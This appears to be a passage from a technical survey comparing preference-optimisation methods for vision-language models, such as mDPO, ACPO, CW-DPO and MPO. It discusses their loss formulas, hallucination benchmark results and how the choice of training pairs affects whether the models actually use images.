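| Descriptions with an absent object | 56.5% | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| AMBER question accuracy | 71.8% | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% | 81.7% |
| MMStar, a test of general visual ability | 33.3 | 33.4 | 34.2 | 34.8 | 33.8 |

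SymMPO beats mDPO in every row, though often by a small margin. The difference in hallucination rate on MMHalBench is seven answers. On AMBER's questions, most of the gain over DPO remains without the symmetric loss, so it must come largely from the other terms. The symmetric loss has a clearer effect on MMHalBench.

Liu and colleagues also compared SymMPO and mDPO using the same kinds of non-matching image, including crops, noisy copies and synthetic pictures. SymMPO did better with every kind except completely black images, for which no informative response exists, so the choice of image can't be the only reason for its advantage. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cancelling Z, because SymMPO also trains on an extra response for every image.

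Ordinary DPO did best on detailed descriptions, mentioning an absent object in the fewest of them, and the same was true for the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. Liu and colleagues blame their training data, which they built from image captions that often omitted fine details. But DPO's data came from the same source, so this explains at most why the additional terms made things worse. At least for long descriptions, a loss that forces the model to distinguish images isn't always better than one that doesn't.

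### Several non-matching images at once

A model trained with only one non-matching image per example may learn to notice only one kind of difference. If the original shows a red apple and the other a green one, colour is enough to tell them apart. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces MISP-DPO, which contrasts each image with three others.

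This requires a ranking model for more than two items. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by giving each item a chance of coming first in proportion to e raised to its reward. For a fixed chosen response, matching image m and non-matching images m₁, m₂ and m₃,

P(m comes first) = e^R(m) / [e^R(m) + e^R(m₁) + e^R(m₂) + e^R(m₃)]

where R is the implicit reward of the chosen response with that image. The image part of the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It starts at log 4, or 1.386, because at first all four images are equally likely to win.

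The gradient then concentrates on whichever non-matching image still fits the response best. If the three non-matching images have implicit rewards 3, 2 and 0 below that of the matching image, they receive 4%, 11% and 84% of the downward push. With only one non-matching image, the formula reduces to the image-pair loss. The formula also has the same theoretical problem as that loss, since each of the four images has its own Z.

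Li and colleagues choose the three images from COCO, a large collection of photographs. They compute the difference between each candidate's CLIP vector and the original's, then pass it through a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a small number of active units. Candidates score highly if this difference is large or hard to reconstruct. They then pick images one by one, favouring those that differ from the original in ways the images already picked do not.

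They trained on about 5,000 pairs in which people had marked and corrected segments of the responses. The table shows the average improvement over the untrained model across five benchmarks.

| Model | DPO | mDPO | Three random images | MISP-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | +21.1% | +0.2% | +22.2% | +30.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +3.9% | −1.2% | −0.4% | +5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +13.1% | +10.5% | +8.6% | +19.9% |

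Three carefully chosen images did better than three random ones on every model. On the two Qwen models, random images did worse than no image contrast. Using more than three chosen images did not improve results further.

mDPO's poor showing is surprising, but Li and colleagues describe their mDPO baseline as using a non-matching image made by diffusion, which adds noise, and not a crop. It also had a beta of 0.1, while MISP-DPO had 0.5. So the comparison isn't a clean test of the original recipe. The strength of plain DPO is more informative. On LLaVA it cut the MMHalBench hallucination rate from 51.0% to 37.5% with no image contrast, perhaps because corrections to specific segments leave fewer differences in style for the model to exploit.

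POPE, one of the five benchmarks, consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The absent objects range from random to deliberately misleading. LLaVA's accuracy was 84.4% before training, 83.0% after DPO and 83.9% after MISP-DPO. A large reduction in hallucination on open questions therefore did not make this model better at the simple task of detecting objects.

### Preferences over image regions

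A cropped or noisy copy of an image may leave the relevant part untouched or remove it. Zou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies*, use the model's own attention weights to find the region that matters for a question. These weights determine how much each image patch contributes while the model processes the text. Even when the model answered wrongly, its attention was often on the right place, such as a bus number on a street sign.

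They first enlarged these regions by warping the image, without any training. This raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, from 49.3% to 58.1%. Zou and colleagues conclude that the model had found the evidence but hadn't relied on it enough. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that an enlarged region covers more patches, so the model receives more detail about it and small text becomes easier to read.

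Their method, oriented pickup preference optimisation (OPPO), turns the idea into a loss. Each image has an enlarged version and a noisy version. Writing ℓ for the change in the chosen response's log-likelihood since the reference model,

evidence loss = −log σ(beta₁ × [ℓ(enlarged) − ℓ(original)]) − log σ(beta₂ × [ℓ(original) − ℓ(noisy)])

This is a chain of two image-pair losses, so the objection about Z applies to both. The chosen response should become more likely as the evidence for it gets clearer.

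OPPO adds this to ordinary DPO, along with a span term and a token term. The span term gives extra weight to the segment where the chosen and rejected responses differ most, such as a number or a name. The token term is meant to limit the divergence from the reference model at each token. Minimising it as printed would increase the divergence on rejected responses, so the formula probably has a sign error.

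The table shows results for LLaVA-NeXT, with 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| DPO | 9.0% |
| mDPO | 8.7% |
| OPPO | 4.3% |
| OPPO without the evidence loss | 9.0% |
| OPPO with the enlarged region shifted at random | 7.5% |

Both the evidence loss and the location of the enlarged region affect the result, which is good evidence that the contrast between images contributes to it. The role of the text terms is less clear, because removing either one raised the figure to between 6.6% and 7.0%, but removing both raised it only to 5.7%.

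On the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the methods barely differ. The hallucination rate on MMHalBench was 27.5% before training, 27.0% with DPO, 27.2% with mDPO and 25.4% with OPPO. The highest and lowest rates differ by about two answers. The results for LLaVA-1.5 need some caution because seven of the mDPO values that Zou and colleagues report are identical to those in *MDPO*, although they say they re-evaluated every baseline.

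### When image and text disagree

Another way to test whether a model relies on an image is to pair the image with text that conflicts with it. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, gave models a question with two passages, one as text and one as an image of the printed passage, and counted how often the models followed each. The passages supported different answers, and both answers contradicted what the model had said without any passage.

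Before preference training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mostly followed whichever source came last. Lee and colleagues then trained it with DPO on 1,834 pairs. Each prompt contained an image of a passage that someone had altered to support a false answer. The chosen response was the true answer and the rejected response was the false one. Their measure of reliance is

image-over-text gap = 100 × (image rate − text rate) / (image rate + text rate)

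where the rates are the shares of questions on which the model followed each source. A value of 100 means that it followed only images, and −100 only text.

| Order of the sources | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Image, then text | −68.9 | −88.1 |
| Text, then image | +68.5 | +65.6 |

The text and the image were equally misleading. When the text came last, the model followed it about 5 times as often as the image before DPO and about 16 times as often afterwards. When the image came last, DPO only slightly weakened the model's preference for the image.

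SFT did better. It reduced the preference for the image from 73.8 to 52.0 when the image came last, and barely changed the preference in the other order. The comparison isn't like for like, because the SFT data also included 786 examples in which an image and a description disagreed.

The pairs in this experiment rewarded the model for rejecting the text in the image, so the experiment doesn't test DPO as a way to make models use images more. The images also contained only printed text, so the results may not carry over to photographs. But the pairs have the same weakness as those in the no-image control. A model that already knows the true answer can widen the gap by favouring familiar answers, without learning when to trust an image. The uneven result across the two orders is consistent with such a shortcut.

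### Does less hallucination mean more use of the image?

Most of the evidence for image-pair losses comes from benchmarks that penalise false statements. A model can score higher on these benchmarks by using the image better or by making fewer risky claims. The drop in Bunny's coverage suggests that both can happen at once.

Results are less favourable on tasks that a model can't solve by being cautious. On KIE-HVQA, a benchmark for reading text in images, Zou and colleagues measured an accuracy of 43.5% before training. It fell to 29.0% with DPO, 31.6% with OPPO and 27.8% with mDPO, so mDPO's image pairs did not prevent the loss. They attribute part of the fall to the benchmark's long instructions, which preference training may have made the model worse at following. This is plausible, since accuracy on another text-reading benchmark rose by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

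Zou and colleagues also come closest to measuring the difference between Model A and Model B. They compared the log-probabilities of accurate and hallucinated responses before and after training, both with the image and with the text alone.

| Training | Growth of the gap with the image | Growth of the gap from text alone |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| OPPO | +0.50 | +0.51 |

Under DPO, the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew more without the image than with it. This is stronger evidence of unconditional preference than the no-image control because it is a direct measure of the gap rather than a benchmark score.

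OPPO has the better balance, but its gap grew about as much without the image as with it. If the two columns use the same responses and the same scale, the image's contribution to the gap (the gap with the image minus the gap without it) fell by 0.09 under DPO and by 0.01 under OPPO. By this measure, OPPO roughly maintained the image's influence but did not increase it, even though its loss was designed around visual evidence. However, an average over whole responses could hide a real improvement, since the image may matter for only a few tokens in each one, such as a colour or a number.

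## Can the chosen likelihood be held up in vision-language training?

Several methods keep the chosen response likely in vision-language models, and most of them also raise benchmark scores. None of the studies shows that the higher likelihood comes with better use of the image. The study that argues most directly for such a link measured a DPO run in which the chosen responses ended up more likely than before training.

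### Is displacement worse with images?

Two captions of the same photograph usually agree on most details. For example, "A red car stands outside a bakery" and "A blue car stands outside a bakery" differ in one word. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, argue that when DPO lowers the probability of the rejected caption, it also lowers the probability of correct visual words in the chosen one, such as "car" and "bakery". In their account, the lost probability then goes to words that are common in the model's training text, regardless of what the image shows, so the model hallucinates. They call this visual anchor collapse.

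Part of this argument is the shared-token explanation familiar from text models, which doesn't require an image. It can apply only to words that come after the first difference between the two responses, such as "car" and "bakery". The image-specific part of the claim is about where the probability goes, which is harder to check.

The only direct comparison of text and vision-language training comes from *LeanPO* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and on the video question-answering model LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B. The log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses both fell more steeply in the video model, and the chosen response's implicit reward fell below its starting value of zero. Displacement in the usual sense therefore does occur in models with visual input. The researchers attribute the steeper fall to the redundancy of video and the capacity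 needed to understand it, but the two runs used different models and different data, so video may not be the cause.

Their remedy uses the average log-likelihood per token as the reward, without a reference model, much as SimPO does. They also found that the dataset's correct answers had the lowest average likelihood of the response types they measured, so they gave the model each correct answer as a hint and had it write the chosen response itself. The full method improved LLaVA-NeXT-Video's results by 10.8% on NeXT-QA and 12.4% on Video-MME, two video benchmarks.

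### ACPO's coefficient

Asymmetric constrained preference optimisation (ACPO) reduces the push against the rejected response once the reward margin is large enough for the length of the pair. The target grows with the total number of tokens:

target = δ × (chosen length + rejected length)

ACPO then multiplies the rejected reward by a coefficient α that would bring the margin exactly to the target:

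α = (chosen reward − target) / rejected reward

loss = −log σ(chosen reward − α × rejected reward)

The rewards here are DPO's implicit rewards. The method clamps α between 0 and 1 and treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. In the published runs, Huang and colleagues computed α for each batch and narrowed the limits to 0.3 and 0.95. The table applies the formula to a single pair with 80 tokens in total and δ at 0.1, so the target is 8.

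| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | Margin | α before clamping | α between 0 and 1 | α with the limits in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | 7 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 4 | −10 | 14 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 | −20 | 30 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| −2 | −20 | 18 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the margin is still below the target, so the formula gives ordinary DPO. With the limits used in the runs, it gives DPO-Shift with f at 0.95, the same setting as the study's DPO-Shift baseline. In the second row, the margin has passed the target, and the push against the rejected response has 40% of the weight of the push towards the chosen one. With the gradients from the earlier one-step example, the chosen log-likelihood changes by 4 − 0.4 × 5 = +2, compared with −1 under DPO. The rejected log-likelihood also rises, by 1.4, so the gap grows more slowly than under DPO.

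The coefficient α lowers the penalty on the rejected response only relative to the push on the chosen one, although Huang and colleagues describe it as weakening the penalty. When α reduces the margin from 14 to 8, the factor σ(−margin), which scales both pushes, becomes about 400 times as large as under DPO. The push on the chosen response is then about 400 times as strong as under DPO, and the push against the rejected response is about 160 times as strong. The Adam optimiser cancels much of this shared factor, so the ratio between the pushes probably matters more than their size.

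The bottom row shows that ACPO does not hold the chosen response at any particular likelihood. The pair has passed its target even though the chosen reward is −2, which means the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. If the rejected reward stays at −20 while the chosen reward falls from 4 to −2, α rises from 0.2 to 0.5, so the push against the rejected response gains relative weight as the chosen response loses likelihood.

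The formula also gives odd results when the rejected reward is positive, as it can be early in training. A chosen reward of 1 and a rejected reward of 0.5 give an α of −14, which the clamp raises to its lower limit, even though the margin is far below the target. In the runs, this would cut the push against the rejected response to 30% and might give the chosen response an early lead. Huang and colleagues analyse only the case where the rejected reward is negative.

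They interpret δ = 0.1 as asking for an average log-likelihood advantage of 0.1 per token, which would make the model about 1.1 times as confident in each token. But their reward already multiplies the log-likelihood gap by beta, which is also 0.1. For an 80-token response, a target of 8 therefore requires the gap to widen by 80. That is 1 per token, ten times the advantage they describe, and would make the model about 2.7 times as confident in each token.

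### Did the chosen responses become less likely?

Huang and colleagues trained the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, starting from checkpoints with SFT but no preference training. They used about 320,000 private preference pairs and kept the image encoder and connector frozen. GPT-4o wrote the chosen captions, and the SFT model wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without the image or by continuing the first part of the chosen caption. Other pairs contrasted correct with incorrect answers, or good with bad formatting.

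POPE, the test of whether an object is present, provides their main evidence that DPO harms the use of images.

| Training | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| SimPO | 87.81 | 83.26 |
| DPO-Shift | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | 89.22 | 89.32 |

DPO lowered the score on both models, and ACPO raised it slightly above the starting point. On the larger model DPO-Shift did almost as well as ACPO, but on the smaller one it was no better than DPO. Resampling the test questions showed that ACPO's advantage over DPO on the main hallucination benchmarks was statistically significant, though resampling doesn't account for variation between training runs.

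The implicit rewards fit the explanation less well. With beta at 0.1, each unit of reward corresponds to 10 units of log-likelihood.

| Training | Final chosen reward | Final rejected reward | Margin | Change in chosen log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | about +2 | about −25 | about 27 | about +20 |
| ACPO | about +10 | about −20 | about 30 | about +100 |

DPO did not cause displacement here under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the likelihood of chosen responses before and after training. The average chosen response gained about 20 units of log-likelihood, making it several hundred million times more likely than under the reference model. Huang and colleagues observed that the chosen reward rose at first and began to fall after about 1,000 steps, but stayed above zero.

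ACPO clearly prevented this decline, although the size of its advantage is uncertain. Another plot in the same paper shows a gain in chosen reward of about 8.5 instead of 10, and the two should agree because implicit rewards start at zero. Part of the gain may also come from text both responses share. When a rejected caption has the same opening as the chosen one, DPO's upward and downward pushes on that opening cancel. In ACPO, with α at 0.4, 60% of the upward push remains, so the model is trained on the shared opening much as it would be in SFT.

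An average can also hide losses on individual words. If visual anchor collapse occurs, words such as "car" and "bakery" should lose probability while others gain it, but the reported rewards combine all the words in a response. In text models, Yang and colleagues found that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell on test data too, so it would be informative to check whether the same happens on held-out image captions.

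Other results also suggest that DPO does not generally make models use the image less. On the English part of OCRBench v2, which tests reading and locating text in images, DPO raised the larger model's score from 0.456 to 0.479, and ACPO raised it to 0.485. A model that had stopped using the image should have scored lower. On the smaller model, DPO left the score almost unchanged (0.464 before, 0.462 after), while ACPO raised it to 0.480. ACPO's largest improvement was on MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions about images, where it raised the larger model's score from 0.480 to 0.570, compared with 0.500 for DPO. ACPO's gain on this test may reflect better formatting more than better vision, since part of the training data rewarded correct formatting.

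ACPO's two components affected different benchmarks on the 14-billion-parameter model. Removing the coefficient, which turns the method into DPO, lowered POPE to 86.89 but left MMBench, a broad test of visual skills, at 0.830. Replacing the length-based target with a fixed one gave 88.51 on POPE and 0.808 on MMBench. The experiments did not include DPO with an SFT term, the simplest way to raise the chosen likelihood, although the InternVL developers use one in their own preference training.

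### CW-DPO and easy negatives

A rejected response that has little in common with any plausible answer avoids the problem of shared words but can cause a different one. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, focus on easy negatives, the rejected responses to which the model already assigns a very low probability. They argue that these add almost nothing to the loss but still produce large gradients, which cause the squeezing effect.

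The argument combines two situations. If training has already made a rejected response much less likely, the loss and the factor σ(−margin) shrink together. The danger is greatest when the response was already unlikely under the reference model, because the response then starts with full weight, as in text models. But the loss then starts at 0.693, which is not negligible.

Their method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), reduces the influence of such responses in two stages. The smoothing stage is SFT with an extra penalty:

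loss = −log π(chosen | x) + λ × max(0, C + log π(rejected | x))

Zhang and colleagues say that this prevents the model from dismissing rejected responses too early, but the penalty as printed does the reverse. With C at 50, a rejected response with a log-likelihood of −30 incurs a penalty of 20 × λ, which disappears once the log-likelihood falls to −50. The penalty therefore pushes down the likelihood of a rejected response until it reaches that level, and does nothing to keep the response likely.

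The second stage is DPO with a cooling weight on the rejected reward:

weight = σ((average log-probability per token of the rejected response − floor) / τ)

If the floor is −3 and τ is 0.5, a rejected response with an average token log-probability of −1 keeps 98% of its weight, one at −3 keeps half, and one at −5 keeps 2%. Sequence-level Gate-DPO uses nearly the same rule, but it applies a sigmoid to the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of to the logarithm of that mean.

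To measure squeezing, Zhang and colleagues took a model that had been through the smoothing stage, trained it with each loss on 10,000 simple image captions, and compared its predictions on 1,000 other examples.

| Measure | DPO | CW-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of probability that moved (total variation distance) | about 0.45 | about 0.15 |
| Probability of the most likely token | often above 80% | 50–60% |
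| Calibration error, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy | 0.25 | 0.08–0.10 |

CW-DPO moved less probability and left the model less overconfident. Both results show less squeezing, but neither shows whether the chosen captions became more or less likely.

The main experiments used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which is much larger than the models in most studies of displacement. GPT-4o made the rejected captions by changing a small detail in each chosen caption. CIDEr measures how closely a caption's wording matches captions written by people, and MMMU is a set of exam questions with images.

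| Training | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2% | 84.9% |
| SFT | 136.5 | 71.8% | 86.2% |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6% | 89.6% |
| CW-DPO without the smoothing stage | 137.6 | 71.8% | 86.3% |
| CW-DPO without the second stage | 140.7 | 72.9% | 86.7% |
| CW-DPO with a fixed cooling weight | 141.5 | 73.6% | 88.3% |
| CW-DPO without filtering out the easiest negatives | 137.4 | 73.4% | 87.4% |

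The smoothing stage alone beats both SFT and DPO on all three benchmarks, so much of the improvement comes before any preference optimisation. Replacing the adaptive weight with a fixed one lowers the score by about 1 point on each benchmark. Keeping the easiest negatives lowers CIDEr by 5 points. This is surprising because the cooling weight should already have removed nearly all their influence, so filtering them out seems to have an effect beyond that of the weighting.

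*DA-DPO* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO on existing multimodal data often makes a model worse at general tasks. It attributes this to overfitting and adjusts each pair's influence according to its difficulty. CW-DPO judges only the rejected response, so a pair keeps its full weight if the model assigns the rejected response a high likelihood, even if the model already ranks the two responses correctly.

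### InternVL's mixed preference optimisation

Mixed preference optimisation (MPO) supports the chosen response more directly, by adding an SFT term. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced it after seeing DPO lower the probability of both responses and cause repetitive answers. The loss has three parts:

loss = 0.8 × DPO loss + 0.2 × quality loss + generation loss

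quality loss = −log σ(chosen reward − δ) − log σ(δ − rejected reward)

generation loss = −log π(chosen | m, x) / chosen length

The quality loss, from a method called binary classifier optimisation (BCO), compares each response's reward separately with a threshold δ. Wang and colleagues describe it as teaching absolute quality. However, δ is a moving average of past rewards, so it rises and falls with them. If the chosen and rejected rewards are −1 and −3 and δ has settled at −2, the quality loss is 0.63, the same as for rewards of 1 and −1 with δ at 0. The quality loss can therefore be the same whether or not both responses have become less likely. Only the generation loss is consistently lower when the chosen response is more likely.

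That support starts out weak for long answers. With beta at 0.1, the DPO and quality losses initially give each response a combined weight of 0.05, while the generation loss adds only about 0.003 (1/300) to a chosen response of 300 tokens. If δ lies midway between the two rewards, the weight on the chosen response is 1.07 times the weight on the rejected one at the start, 1.2 times at a margin of 2 and 2.6 times at a margin of 5. In the earlier one-step example, the ratio had to exceed 1.25 for the chosen response's likelihood to rise. Under MPO, that likelihood could therefore fall early in training and rise again later.

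The main ablation trained InternVL2-8B on M3CoT, a set of image-based questions that need several steps of reasoning. The model answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | Direct answer | Step-by-step answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 57.0% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 65.7% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 75.8% | 72.7% |
| DPO and generation loss | 76.4% | 78.9% |
| Quality loss alone | 78.1% | 78.4% |
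| DPO and quality loss | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| MPO | 77.7% | 79.1% |

The generation loss fixed DPO's weakness in step-by-step answers. With DPO alone, 16.4% of responses contained no usable answer because they were gibberish or repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Adding the generation loss reduced this to 0.4%, and MPO reduced it to 0.3%. If these counts come from the same M3CoT questions and unusable answers counted as wrong, DPO was right on about 87% of the questions it answered. Its main problem may have been failing to finish answers, though the questions it left unfinished could also have been harder.

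Wang and colleagues conclude that the SFT term (the generation loss) is essential for step-by-step reasoning. Their own results are less clear, because DPO with the quality loss does nearly as well without it. When they reduced the generation weight in MPO to 0.01, step-by-step answers became worse than direct ones. Yet the combination of DPO and quality loss in their table has no generation loss and doesn't show this problem. These results are hard to reconcile unless the other weights differed. In the same table, MPO beats DPO with a generation loss by only 0.2 points. After training on the full dataset of about 3 million pairs, MPO was better on MathVista (67.0 against 66.4) and MathVision (25.7 against 23.4), but worse on M3CoT (79.2 against 80.4).

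A high chosen likelihood is not enough by itself. SFT trains only to raise this likelihood, yet it scored about 10 points below MPO on step-by-step answers.

Later developers continued to use MPO. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InternVL3*, used about 300,000 pairs and reported that MPO raised the average score on seven reasoning benchmarks from 41.4 to 44.3 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 46.2 to 49.9 for the 14-billion-parameter model. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) describes MPO as preparation for reinforcement learning in a model outside the InternVL series. In *InternVL3.5*, reinforcement learning after MPO raised scores further at every model size, and the combination beat reinforcement learning alone while using half the computing time.

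### A more likely response or better use of the image?

These methods fix different quantities, and none of them fixes the chosen likelihood itself.

| Method | What stays fixed | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| mDPO's anchor term | The chosen reward that the term favours exceeding, zero by default | The chosen reward can fall below it at a cost |
| ACPO | The target margin per token | The level of both rewards |
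| CW-DPO | The likelihood below which a rejected response loses influence | The chosen likelihood |
| MPO | The weight of the generation loss | The chosen likelihood and the threshold in the quality loss |

Preventing the chosen likelihood from falling would not ensure that the model uses the image. Suppose a correct caption has a log-likelihood of −100 with the image and −130 without it, so the image contributes 30. Training might raise these values to −90 and −115. The caption is then more likely, but the image's contribution has dropped to 25. To separate these effects, a study would have to measure the chosen likelihood with and without the image, before and after training. The experiments with ACPO, CW-DPO and MPO did not report this comparison.

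Huang and colleagues come closest, by measuring attention. As the model generated text, ACPO kept on average 4.66% more attention on the image than DPO, and at most 13.9% more. They present their attention maps as a representative case and acknowledge that DPO does not lose visual attention in every answer. Attention to an image is also weak evidence that a model uses it, since Zou and colleagues found models attending to the right part of an image while answering wrongly. In a separate test, Gemini preferred ACPO's answers to DPO's, but it judged them against the dataset's chosen responses, which favours a method that keeps those responses likely.

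The results for MPO suggest that some of its benefit has little to do with vision. On POPE, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.9 with direct answers before training and 87.0 afterwards, so it was no better at detecting objects. Its score with step-by-step answers rose from 82.9 to 88.1. MPO had taught it to reason about an image without losing accuracy. The model's average score on text-only benchmarks also rose, from 62.1 to 63.0, although every training example included an image.

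ACPO, CW-DPO and MPO contrast only responses. Testing each method with and without an image-pair loss, such as those reviewed in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026), could make the visual contribution easier to isolate.

A control with random labels would also help. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one for ordinary DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model. The share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with verified preference pairs, to 7.9% with pairs picked by a reward model and to 8.2% with random pairs. Random pairs therefore produced a tenth of the improvement from verified ones, which suggests that correct labels mattered, although the verified set was also about 70% larger. The paper itself concludes that DPO mildly reduces hallucination whatever the labels.

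## How does the choice of training pairs shape the gap?

A preference pair records only that one response is better than another. Training can therefore widen the gap through any feature that tends to separate chosen responses from rejected ones, such as length, author or the plain style in the earlier red-car example. There are fewer unintended features for training to use when the responses in each pair differ only in the intended respect. Several methods build such pairs, but their published gains don't always carry over to other models and tasks.

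### Three wrong answers to one question

Suppose a photograph shows a cup on a table, the question is "What is on the table?" and the chosen response is "There is a white cup on the table." A developer could pair the chosen response with any of these rejected responses.

| Rejected response | An easy way to widen the gap |
|---|---|
| "The train leaves at noon." | Favour any text that answers the question |
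| "On the table one can see an elegant glass vase, which perhaps holds flowers on special occasions." | Favour short, plain sentences |
| "There is a white bowl on the table." | Favour "cup" over "bowl" |

Only the bowl answer differs from the chosen answer in the object alone. Even with that pair, the model can lower the loss without using the image by making "cup" more likely whatever the image shows, unless other pairs in the dataset have a bowl as the right answer and a cup as the wrong one.

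The pairs also differ in how quickly the gap grows. With beta at 0.1, a reward margin of 2 requires the gap to widen by 20. The vase answer has about 20 tokens, so the gap widens that much if each token loses 1 unit of log-probability. In the bowl answer, most of the change has to come from one word. If the model initially gives "cup" and "bowl" equal probability and training makes "cup" 99 times as likely as "bowl", that word widens the gap by only 4.6. The margin is then 0.46 and the factor σ(−margin) is still 0.39, so the pair keeps most of its influence even after the model has nearly learned it.

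*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides the difference between two responses into the behaviour people prefer, shallow features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Shallow features can mislead training, whereas random variation only increases the amount of data the model needs to find the preferred behaviour.

### Ranking, correcting and editing

The simplest way to make pairs is to rank answers from several models. *Silkie* (2023) did this with GPT-4V as the judge and used the pairs to train Qwen-VL-Chat. The model's score on MMHalBench rose from 2.89 to 3.02, and its score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, rose by 9.1% in relative terms. Always preferring the longest answer made the model worse than before training, and always preferring GPT-4V's own answer helped less consistently than using the rankings, so neither length nor GPT-4V's style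 can explain the whole gain. But the no-image control described earlier used pairs from this dataset, and removing the images made little difference.

For *RLHF-V*, people corrected the model's mistakes instead of ranking its answers. The 13-billion-parameter model Muffin answered about 1,400 prompts, and annotators rewrote only the segments that conflicted with the image. The corrected answer became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. An answer had 64 words and 2.65 corrected segments on average. To focus training on the corrections, Yu and colleagues replaced each log-likelihood in the DPO loss with a weighted average:

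weighted log-likelihood = (sum over unchanged tokens + γ × sum over corrected tokens) / (number unchanged + γ × number corrected)

The sums here are over token log-probabilities, and γ is 5. The table shows how often people found hallucinations in the answers to 146 test prompts.

| Training | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 33.6% |
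| SFT on VQAv2, a set of questions about images | 65.1% | 34.3% |
| The same SFT, then DPO on the corrections | 57.5% | 21.9% |
| The same SFT, then weighted DPO on the corrections | 55.5% | 21.9% |

The 34.8% reduction that the paper highlights is in hallucinated objects. Hallucinations of all kinds fell by 26%, and half of that reduction came from the SFT. The corrections seem to account for the drop in hallucinated objects, since SFT alone did not reduce them. The weighting mattered much less than the pairs, because the two kinds of DPO differ by only about three answers. After training on only 200 corrections, the model hallucinated about as often as it did after training on roughly ten times as many ranked pairs from an earlier dataset.

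Yu and colleagues also tested whether models hallucinate objects that usually go with a scene, such as people in a street. For common objects, their model's hallucination rate was 3.9% across all images and 5.6% in scenes where those objects are typical. The corresponding rates for LLaVA-1.5 were 21.8% and 31.0%. Yu and colleagues take their model's smaller percentage-point increase as a sign of robustness, but both models' rates were slightly more than 40% higher in the typical scenes. Training made hallucinations rarer but did not clearly weaken the influence of a familiar scene.

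*VaPR* takes the opposite approach and adds errors to good answers. GPT-4o edits responses from an SFT dataset to make 30,000 pairs, changing only the words that matter for the task, such as a number in a counting question. On average, the two responses in a pair are 6 word edits apart and differ in length by 3 tokens, compared with 30 to 97 edits and 15 to 27 tokens in four earlier datasets. When models trained on the earlier datasets, the share of pairs with a positive margin levelled off too early, which *VaPR* interprets as a sign that the models were exploiting style and length.

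Training on the edited pairs raised average scores on ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-1.5, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, over the same models before training. The gains were smaller for the newer models. When Qwen3-32B, an open model, did the editing, the trained models kept 99% of the performance. If that held for Qwen2.5-VL, the 1% loss would leave only about a third of its 1.5% gain.

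### Negatives from altered images

An editor may insert errors that the model would never make itself. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining*, instead alter the image so that the model produces its own errors. Their method, MBPO, first selects 10,000 answers that depend strongly on the image, as measured by

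image information gain = log π(response | image, prompt) − log π(response | blank image, prompt)

This is the image's contribution, as in the earlier caption example, but measured against a blank image instead of no image. MBPO then changes the pixels in 20 small steps, each of which makes the correct answer less likely. A person would not notice the changes, but the model loses much of the evidence it needs and relies more on what usually appears together in text. Its answer to the altered image becomes the rejected response for the original image.

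This procedure doesn't guarantee that the rejected answer is wrong, since the model could still give a correct answer in different words. The chosen and rejected answers also still come from different sources, the former from a dataset and the latter from the model.

MBPO also replaces the DPO loss, using a variant of GRPO that pushes the chosen and rejected responses with equal strength in opposite directions. It adds about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions that the model answers during training. Liu and colleagues report better results on general visual tasks and fewer hallucinations for Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These results are for the combined method, so the same pairs might do better or worse under DPO.

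### When the chosen response is off-policy

The four methods take their responses from different authors.

| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Silkie | Higher-ranked answer from a pool of models | Lower-ranked answer from the pool |
| RLHF-V | Model's answer after human correction | The same answer before correction |
| VaPR | Answer from an SFT dataset | The same answer with an inserted error |
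| MBPO | Answer from an SFT dataset | Model's own answer to the altered image |

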